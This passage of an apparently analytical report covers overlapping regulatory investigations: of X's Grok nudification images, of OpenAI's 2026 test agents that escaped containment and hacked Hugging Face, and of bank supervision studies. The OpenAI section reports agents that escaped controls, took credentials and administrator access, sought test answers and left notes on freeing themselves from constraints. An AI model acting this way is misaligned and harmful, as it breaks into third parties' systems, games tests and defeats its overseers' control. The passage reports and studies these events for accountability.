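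In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom must ask a court to order internet providers to cut access to a service, or to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom can start the court process only while a service is still breaching its duties, and that a company can avoid an order by fixing the problem or shutting out British users, even if it could easily reverse the change afterwards.

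Ofcom can also apply for interim orders, but these are hardly quicker. It has to show that the company is probably failing in its duties and that the harm is too serious to wait for the end of the investigation. Griffiths writes that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggests letting Ofcom apply once it has grounds to suspect a breach, if the matter is urgent and could seriously harm the public. He also suggests letting Ofcom order a company to act in urgent cases without going to court, subject to safeguards.

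The EU's version falls between the two. The Commission can impose interim measures on a large platform without going to court if the matter is urgent, users risk serious damage and there is already a plausible case that the platform broke the law. When it opened its investigation of X, the Commission warned that it might use this power "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. X had announced its main adjustment twelve days earlier, which probably made the power harder to use.

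A fast block protects people while investigators work and gives the company a reason to negotiate. But it also cuts off users who did nothing wrong and gives investigators no documents. The lower the threshold for blocking, the greater the risk of error. Ofcom had warned in February that blocking a site would be a significant intervention because of its effect on freedom of expression. Griffiths's proposal to order the company directly, for example to switch off image editing, seems better suited to a case like this because it would stop the harmful feature and leave the rest of the service alone.

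### Two British regulators and one chatbot

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, does not cover every chatbot. It applies to services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. Suppose a man asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph. If he asks Grok's account on X, other users can see the picture, and Ofcom can examine whether X assessed and reduced the risk of such images. If he makes the same request in Grok's own app and keeps the result to himself, Ofcom can act only if the picture is pornographic, and then only on whether the service checks its users' ages.

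On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that it was not investigating xAI and could not currently investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The same day, only three weeks after Ofcom opened its own case, the ICO opened cases against both X's European company, X Internet Unlimited Company, and xAI's American one, X.AI LLC. Unlike Ofcom, the ICO can examine both of the man's requests, because the colleague's photograph is personal data wherever he uploads it. *X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes the ICO's case as arguably more straightforward than Ofcom's.

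Ofcom and the ICO want different documents. Ofcom needs X's assessment of the risk of illegal content, which the law has required since March 2025, and evidence of how quickly X took images down. It sent X legally binding requests in the week after it opened the case and has sent more since. The ICO (2026) is examining the companies' legal grounds for using people's photographs, their technical design choices and the safeguards they applied. Both regulators will want any internal tests of whether Grok refused to undress people.

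Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok itself in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Such tests give a regulator something to compare with the company's answers, as the road tests did in the Volkswagen case. But they only show how a product behaves when it is tested, and X had already changed Grok by February. Only the company's records can establish how the model behaved in December and what staff knew about it.

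Ofcom can share more with the ICO than the ICO can share in return. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets anyone, including Ofcom, give the ICO information it needs for its work, despite other secrecy rules. ICO staff may pass on what a company has told them only for limited reasons, such as the needs of the ICO's own work, court proceedings or an overriding public interest. The ICO could probably justify sending Ofcom an important document, but it would have to justify each one. X must therefore assume that whatever it tells Ofcom about Grok could reach the ICO. This gives X a reason to answer narrowly, but the law requires complete and accurate answers to Ofcom's requests, and Ofcom can fine a company that fails to give them.

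Ofcom can also fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, and the ICO up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher in each case. X could be fined by both over the same images, because Ofcom would be penalising how it ran a social network and the ICO how it used personal data.

The ICO still listed the Grok cases among its open investigations in October. In the same week it published changes that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made or promised to make to how they handle personal data. xAI was not among the ten, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). The ICO said it would keep working with developers that engage constructively and would intervene where companies exposed people to avoidable harm.

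### The Commission's powers and Ireland's privacy case

The Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms. For the largest platforms, the Act makes the Commission the main supervisor and gives it several ways to obtain evidence:

- It can demand information, and fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers to a formal decision.
- It can interview anyone who agrees to talk.
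- It can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and require staff to explain how its algorithms work.
- It can order a company to keep documents.

If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission has used these powers on X in stages. It asked the company about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The retention order followed on 8 January 2026. It extended an earlier order about X's algorithms and covered all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. A spokesperson said then that the order did not signal a new investigation. The Commission opened one 18 days later, when the records were already protected. Vergnolle described the case as unresolved on 3 December, less than a month before the order was due to expire. The Commission would need to extend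 it again if the case continued into 2027.

The European Commission is formally investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being among those risks. X also had to send the Commission a special risk report before releasing any feature that would critically change its risks. An official told The Irish Times that the inquiry covers all of Grok's features on X, not only image editing (*European Commission opens investigation into Grok's 'nudification' feature*, 2026).

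Opening a case under the Act also stops national platform regulators from pursuing the matter themselves. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would otherwise share responsibility for X, because X's European company is in Ireland. When critics urged it to act in January, it said it was working through the Commission. It now supports the Commission's inquiry under Article 66(3) of the Act, according to RTÉ, and can use its own powers inside Ireland when the Commission asks. The Act is designed to work this way, and the arrangement has apparently caused no delay.

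The Act leaves the privacy authorities' powers in place. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for X under the GDPR's one-stop shop, and it told the company on 16 February that it was opening an inquiry. It is examining whether X followed the basic principles of data processing, had a legal basis, built data protection into the design, and carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before any high-risk use of personal data (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The inquiry names only X's European company. Ireland would be the lead authority for X.AI LLC only if that company had its main European base there.

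Both laws therefore require a company to write down the risks of a feature like this one before releasing it, in separate documents for two authorities. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk, while accepting that it was a "highly adversarial area". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok, either as part of X or as a related system, although X could argue that it was a separate service outside their scope. If X had written an impact assessment under the GDPR that discussed sexualised images, it could hardly tell the Commission that it had not foreseen the problem. If it wrote neither document, each authority would have a simple breach to prove.

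The two authorities cannot freely pool their files to make this comparison. The DSA allows the Commission to use what it collects through information requests, interviews and inspections only for the purposes of that Act, and its officials have a duty of professional secrecy. The Irish regulator can use the GDPR to demand the same documents from X, but it first has to know that they exist. The EU treaties' duty of sincere cooperation, which the Court of Justice relied on in the Meta case, binds EU institutions as well as national authorities. It would at least support consultation about overlapping questions, though it does not override the secrecy rules.

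Coordination would also help the two authorities defend their fines against a *ne bis in idem* challenge. As in the Belgian postal case, the two laws have different aims, since the DSA makes platforms manage risks and the GDPR protects personal data.

### X's answers and the charge of political targeting

X answered Ofcom's first questions by the 9 January deadline. Ofcom opened its case three days later because the answer had not satisfied it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. India's government was not fully satisfied with X's first reply either and was expected to ask for step-by-step details of the company's plans. After the January restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" and continued its investigation to learn what had gone wrong.

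The cases against X concern whether the company assessed and reduced a risk that its own tool had created, so arguing that users are responsible for the pictures they request does not answer them. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, made that argument on 8 January, breaking with his colleagues in government. Users do commit offences when they share such images, and since 6 February it has also been a crime in Britain to create or request them.

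Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, and X called the search of its Paris offices politically motivated. The French prosecutors replied that they wanted X to comply with French law. The Commission had told reporters in January that it applied the DSA rigorously and that the images were illegal. The ICO said it had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach and would consider the companies' arguments first.

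The charge has some basis, because X and the Commission were already in conflict. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate DSA case, and Musk attacked the decision. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court but also offered changes to its service, which the Commission accepted on 15 July 2026, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). An authority may well examine a company's next mistake more closely after such a dispute.

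However, political hostility does not explain all the inquiries well. The governments of India, Indonesia and Malaysia are not obviously involved in a quarrel between Musk and European regulators, and two of them acted more severely than any European authority. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who sponsored a law against sharing intimate images without consent, called the Grok pictures "unacceptable and a clear violation of my legislation". The number of authorities involved also makes it less likely that any one of them invented the problem.

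*Le Monde* reported in March 2026, in an article that Vergnolle cites, that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. By July the French authorities had also reported Musk to American authorities, according to a headline in *Le Courrier du Vietnam*. A privacy or online-safety regulator would ask whether X had managed a risk badly, and would have little reason to ask whether anyone had profited from it. The suspicion remains unproven, but if it is right, it would change how the other authorities should read X's explanations.

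Journalists have supplied some of the most specific claims about safeguards. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Investigators could quickly check the team's size with a binding request for information.

Vergnolle writes that the American government is pressing Europe to scale back enforcement of the DSA. She thinks that if the Commission cannot secure consequences over images of child abuse, where the illegality is least in doubt, it has little hope of doing so on contested subjects such as disinformation. Meanwhile, an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect in the first week of December 2026, before the Commission had decided whether X broke the DSA.

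## OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026: US states, the FTC and the EU AI Office

Anyone on X could see the pictures Grok made, but OpenAI says it did not know its software had broken into another company until that company told it.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, meaning they could take long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each step. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents escaped from the test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were trying to find the answers to the test, according to Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*.

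Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said an AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software.

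According to California's complaint, summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint also lists earlier cases involving RubyGems (a library of shared software), the Wikimedia Foundation and the German site DseWiki. In other cases, agents took data from Australian government websites or gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

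### Demands from August to November

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Stated legal ground | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa | Consumer protection and data privacy law | Demand that OpenAI preserve records and stop similar tests |
| 20 August | Alabama | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Subpoena, with answers due on 14 September |
| 24 August | EU AI Office | AI Act | First formal requests for information to model developers |
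| Early September | California | State law | Formal investigation |
| About 30 September | California | State law | Subpoena |
| 30 September | FTC | Consumer protection | Confirmation of an investigation already under way |
| 14 October | FTC | Consumer protection | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| By 14 October | EU AI Office | AI Act | Public confirmation of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
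| 16 November | California | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Suit against OpenAI |

The states acted first, when 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thirteen days after the company's disclosure. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), they demanded internal communications, model logs and other records. The letter also covered any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. The attorneys general warned that losing records "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue", meaning penalties for destroying evidence, as Fox Business reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

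After receiving a letter like this, a company cannot later claim that it did not expect a lawsuit, even though the letter is not a court order. The FTC sent its own demands ten weeks later, so the states' letter may also have protected records for federal investigators. OpenAI had its own reasons to keep the evidence, since it was already reviewing the incident with Hugging Face. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to further research. If OpenAI still has that exact version, investigators could examine the model that escaped, which is often impossible once a developer has updated its product.

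The 15 states also wanted OpenAI to stop this type of testing until it showed that it could contain the models. The demand is understandable because the test itself caused the harm. But developers also use such tests to learn what a model can do, and a developer that runs fewer of them has fewer bad results to give regulators.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further than the joint letter by issuing a subpoena on 20 August, which he announced four days later. His office called the incident an "AI lab leak" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) and said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

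The subpoena, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), contains 16 requests. Several go beyond the July attack and ask for all documents about any other occasion when an OpenAI agent entered a system without permission or used exposed login details. It defines the July events partly by citing OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", so a later edit to the post could not narrow the inquiry. Whoever prepared OpenAI's answers had to list every privileged document and swear that the company had withheld nothing else.

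California attorney general Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. In 2025 he was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring, in a binding agreement that required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office served its subpoena at the end of September, according to its announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

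The FTC's investigation started independently of the July attack. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency opened it before the OpenAI model escaped, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) dates the opening to the summer. The FTC made it public only on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations, but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

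The FTC also plans to make senior AI executives testify. It settled the Facebook case without questioning Mark Zuckerberg under oath. This time it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives within weeks, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

### Other cases against OpenAI

Several state cases against OpenAI in 2026 are unrelated to the escaped agents. In June a coalition of 42 attorneys general sent the company a subpoena about advertising, its use of data and its treatment of minors, days after reports that it had filed to go public. On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI for allegedly marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. Eight states brought another child-safety suit on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands.

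The same documents, such as an internal complaint about rushed safety work, may still matter in more than one case. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. In its subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI to name every employee who raised a concern about the safety of its model testing, and to produce the documents. Florida also signed the August letter about Hugging Face, so its lawyers are interested in both sets of records.

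OpenAI's reported plan to sell shares could make the SEC another investigator. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to avoid Facebook's mistake of describing something that has already happened as a future risk.

### Evidence outside OpenAI

In most AI failures the developer holds nearly all the evidence, but when agents break into other organisations, those organisations have records too. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in its own systems and published a technical timeline, which Alabama cited in its subpoena alongside OpenAI's account. Each organisation that OpenAI warned can check its own logs. Authorities can therefore compare OpenAI's description of an incident with records that OpenAI did not write, much as American regulators eventually compared Volkswagen's emissions claims with road tests.

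Journalists found some of the most useful facts. Alabama cites a Reuters article of 24 July, whose headline reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. Alabama's subpoena also quotes a press report that the agents' notes "laid out instructions for how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints". Without that report, the attorneys general would have had little reason to ask for the notes, and OpenAI may be the only one that has them.

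Outside records are less helpful for deciding whether OpenAI was careless. Hugging Face's logs show what the agents did on its servers, but investigators depend on OpenAI's files and employees to learn who approved the test, what warnings the staff had given and why nobody at OpenAI noticed for days.

The targets abroad also give more authorities a reason to investigate. Australian officials have an interest in the data taken from Australian government websites. A German organisation whose system an agent entered may have to report a data breach to its own privacy regulator. German regulators may not have to wait for the Irish regulator, which OpenAI might argue is its lead authority in the EU. The one-stop shop, which gives a company a single lead authority, applies only if the company makes its decisions about personal data at its European base, and OpenAI's American staff presumably made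 the decisions about these tests.

### What OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI has disclosed more than Volkswagen or Cruise did in their first months. It publicly identified its own models within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), it told the EU's AI Office about the incident. It warned other organisations whose systems its agents had entered, and says it has published a technical report. It told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

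In its complaint, California treats these disclosures as inadequate. It alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state says that the messages described only some of the security incidents, and only in general terms, and that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

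These accounts can both be true, because a company can give a regulator a total and still withhold the records behind it. Bonta described the July attack as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that *The Guardian*'s report of his remarks did not explain what the others were. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes them as more than 80 escapes from containment. A count like this could include both serious break-ins and cases where an agent merely read a web page it should not have opened, and only the records could show how many there were of each.

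The complaint is also one side's account, and some of what it describes could have innocent explanations. OpenAI had less than seven weeks between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and companies often hand over documents in stages while their lawyers negotiate the scope of a request. Redactions in messages to outsiders may protect the organisations that the agents had entered. Neither explanation accounts for the lack of internal documents, if the complaint is right about that. OpenAI should also have expected the request, because the 15 states had asked for much the same records on 3 August, and Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

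The AI Office also decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily were insufficient, and then sent its requests to both companies. Euronews first reported this, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office and Bonta's office have different laws and no obvious reason to help each other's case, so their agreement makes it more likely that OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were thin. It does not prove that the company was hiding something, because regulators nearly always want more than a firm volunteers.

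Overlapping investigations probably gave OpenAI some reason to be guarded. By October its lawyers had to assume that a frank internal account given to one authority could reach other authorities, people suing the company or future shareholders. But OpenAI would have had good reason to be cautious even if only Bonta's office had been investigating, since that office could sue and later did. Nothing public shows that OpenAI gave Alabama more than it gave California, or cited one inquiry as its reason for not answering another.

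The lawsuit gave Bonta's office another way to get the documents. A company that responds poorly to a subpoena may face a separate court fight over each request. In a lawsuit, a judge can order both sides to exchange evidence and require employees to testify. New Mexico's suit against Facebook brought out internal messages this way, though it took years.

### Employees and outside evaluators

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. Developers give such evaluators access to models and internal information so they can check the developers' safety claims. A company has a legitimate interest in deciding which confidential information evaluators see, but an evaluator that sees only what the company chooses relies on the same selected information as everyone else. Without knowing what the three employees shared, outsiders cannot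 tell whether it was trade secrets or safety concerns that OpenAI should have disclosed itself.

American whistleblower laws generally protect reports of suspected violations to the government, and some protect internal complaints, but a report to a private evaluator is usually neither. An engineer who thinks a test is unsafe therefore takes less legal risk by contacting an attorney general than by talking to the researchers best able to judge the problem. The 15 states had asked OpenAI in August to protect employees who report potentially unlawful or harmful conduct.

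Alabama's request for names could discourage the people it is meant to help. To comply, OpenAI must list every employee who raised a concern about testing. The list would help investigators find witnesses, but employees who know about it might raise their next concern by telephone, or not at all, especially after the dismissals. Marshall's office could reduce that risk by asking for the complaints with the names removed and contacting the employees who wrote them only if necessary.

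The FTC's investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. Evaluators including METR have also told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. METR may therefore have evidence the FTC needs. The agency can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who holds relevant documents, so a demand does not necessarily mean it suspects METR of wrongdoing. An unnamed source told Axios that the agency would also send demands to outside AI organisations later, according to Stanciuc.

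The inquiry could still make outside evaluation harder. A developer that expects a federal agency to collect METR's files may share less with METR or insist on stricter confidentiality terms. Regulators would then lose one of the few sources independent of the developers. A demand limited to the incidents would do less damage than one covering everything the evaluators have learned about each company.

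### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the office had requested information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those sent on 24 August.

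Under the AI Act, a developer that ignores a request for information, or gives a false or incomplete answer, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the information is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office has complained about the voluntary documents, and if the formal answers are also inadequate, it will have a legal ground for examining the models directly, which no American state has.

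The AI Office must also establish that the Act covers what happened. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Euronews presented the cases as the first test of the rules in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute how far the rules reach, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

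OpenAI's best argument concerns the research model, which seems to fit the exception exactly because the company tested it internally and never released it. Legislators had reason to include the exception, since developers need to find out what a model does before they sell it, and a rule that treated every laboratory failure as a breach could discourage testing.

The AI Office has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which Arnold and Llerena distinguish from the unreleased model. Tests of a model that is already on the European market are not pre-release tests. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks from the models' development as well as their use. OpenAI could reply that it had tested a special version with weaker safeguards, which no customer could use. That reply would be more convincing if OpenAI had changed the model itself than if it had only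 switched off filters around it.

The AI Office might also have authority over the research model if OpenAI built it by continuing to train a model it had already released. Guidelines that the Commission published in 2025 treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, and count the developer's later training as part of the same model. The AI Office could therefore argue that the research model and the released one are legally the same. OpenAI has described the research model as more capable, but that does not show how it was built.

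The exception does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this probably helps the AI Office less than it seems to. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents inside a closed environment. It would be odd to treat a containment failure as a planned real-world test.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life and to report serious cybersecurity breaches connected with it. They will find it awkward to argue that an internal test was outside the AI Office's remit. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and a court would have to apply the exception as legislators wrote it.

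Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act but that the Act may not cover future incidents. For example, a company might run its most capable model only internally and release a weaker one. If only the internal model escaped, the company could claim the exception for the whole episode. The public would then know least about the models that could do the most harm. The requests Virkkunen described avoid some of this dispute, because questions about security and monitoring of model use also apply to products already on sale.

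### Consumer law and a computer attack

None of the American authorities has announced a case under computer crime law. The main federal hacking statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. Carelessness is easier to pursue under consumer protection law, but Hugging Face is a business and the attack did not deceive its customers. Investigators therefore need a misleading statement or an unfair practice that affected consumers, which is why the FTC asked for marketing material.

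California's suit relies on two older kinds of law. The first, its Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing. The second, public nuisance, lets the state act against conduct that harms a whole community. It does not require a misleading statement, so it suits the allegation that OpenAI endangered people who had never used its products. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's unsafe experiments.

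OpenAI could answer that testing a model to understand its risks benefits the public, and that it meant to contain the agents. The state would reply that it objects to how OpenAI ran the tests. Public nuisance claims have succeeded in unusual cases before, including one that local governments in California won against makers of lead paint. A court may still hesitate to treat separate computer intrusions as one continuing harm to the community.

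The state is seeking an injunction, OpenAI's gains from the conduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost $200,000. If the court counted each Californian who saw a misleading statement, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion. The New Mexico jury counted Facebook's violations in a similar way. An injunction may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because a judge in San Francisco could then control how it tests its most powerful models.

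Bonta has an advantage that most attorneys general lack because OpenAI had already promised security measures and a committee to review each model in the 2025 restructuring agreement. Proving that a company broke a specific promise is usually easier than proving that it was careless. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook similarly helped the agency obtain the later $5 billion penalty. News reports of Bonta's suit mention only the nuisance and unfair competition claims, but the agreement could still be evidence of what OpenAI had promised. The agreement also exposes Bonta to the criticism that he approved the company's new structure and then failed to check how the promises were working.

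California also has a law for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires them to report critical safety incidents. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' notes about escaping OpenAI's constraints might come close to that second category. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty under this law to report it. Arnold and Llerena use the same incident to argue that American law needs stronger requirements to share information.

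### Anthropic and the complaint of unfair treatment

OpenAI has publicly said that the California suit singles out one company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". It was more conciliatory toward the FTC, promising to "engage constructively".

The closest comparison is with Anthropic, one of whose recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in the summer of 2026. The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of similar length on the same day, and the AI Office sent requests to both companies, so neither regulator can fairly be accused of singling out OpenAI. Axios reported that Anthropic thinks the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

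The letter from the 15 states, Alabama's subpoena and the California suit all concern OpenAI alone. The difference in scale between its incidents and those at other companies probably explains most of this focus. OpenAI warned dozens of organisations and acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, and it learned of the worst of them only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta's office also said it was monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law.

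However, those figures came from OpenAI. A competitor that had looked less carefully, or told the authorities less, would appear to have a better record. If attorneys general choose whom to sue by the number of incidents a company admits, other developers will have a reason to count fewer. Investigators can limit this by asking every large developer the same questions, as the FTC has started to do with its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Records from organisations whose systems agents have entered could also show which developers failed to count incidents.

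### Federal efforts to limit state AI law

States have taken most of the public steps against OpenAI while the federal government has been trying to restrict their power over AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta lobbied against it, according to his office, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission asked whether it could override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in December (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Also in December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

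Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, argue that a developer cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules for one model, and that a single large state could end up making policy for the whole country. Opponents answer that Congress has not written national rules to replace the state ones, and that states can respond sooner to new kinds of harm. The events of August 2026 give the opponents some support, because the states sent their preservation letter while the FTC's investigation was still secret.

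Federal efforts to override state law mainly threaten laws written specifically for AI, and they would not easily stop the Hugging Face cases. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Alabama and California are also relying on laws that apply to any business, including California's public nuisance statute, which dates from 1872. Congress could still pass a law broad enough to block general consumer claims about AI. OpenAI could also argue that a state court order about its testing conflicts with federal policy, but it would first need a federal rule that clearly governs such tests.

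The federal approach relies more on the companies themselves. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that developers have begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump laid out. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal group on advanced AI, has told companies to report rogue behaviour immediately and fix it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is one of the group's leaders, so a company's lawyers would have to ask whether a report to the group could help the FTC build a case against the company. Companies would probably report more if a written rule set out how the FTC may use their reports.

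The dispute over state power does not strictly follow party lines. All 15 attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans, as is the president whose administration wants to limit state AI laws. Marshall said that states "have to act to protect their consumers" while balancing that against innovation and American competitiveness. The office of Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI under state law while a Republican-led FTC was investigating the company. A settlement between OpenAI and the FTC would not bind Alabama or California unless they agreed to it, just as the FTC's release of Facebook in 2019 left the states free to sue.

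## What statistical studies of overlapping regulators find

Nearly every company described so far was pursued by several authorities, so these cases cannot show how the companies would have fared with a single investigator. Economists have tried to answer that kind of question with data on thousands of firms, mostly in American banking and finance. Their studies do not cover AI developers, and they examine three different kinds of overlap.

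Rules overlap when two or more agencies regulate the same subject. X, for example, had to assess the risks of Grok under both the DSA and the GDPR. Companies pay for overlapping rules every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Supervision overlaps when two or more agencies routinely examine the same firm, which is normal for American banks but not yet for AI developers. Investigations overlap when two or more authorities look into the same event, as they are doing with OpenAI's escaped agents. Most of the statistical evidence concerns rules and supervision, so it may show that duplicate forms are expensive, but not whether a second investigator would have found a missing document.

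### Bank examiners who take turns

A bank chartered by an American state has two supervisors. One is the state's banking department, and the other is federal, either the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to its system or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. Examiners visit the bank, review its loans and rate it from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe difficulty). The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators let it merge or open branches. In 1994 Congress allowed the two supervisors to take turns, so that banks would not face two examinations in the same year. They generally alternate every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks.

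*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this schedule to compare state and federal examiners on the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Such comparisons usually mislead because banks can choose their regulators. If weak banks move to a lenient regulator, that regulator will give many bad ratings and look strict. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator as its existing ones were growing more critical of its property appraisals and riskier loans.

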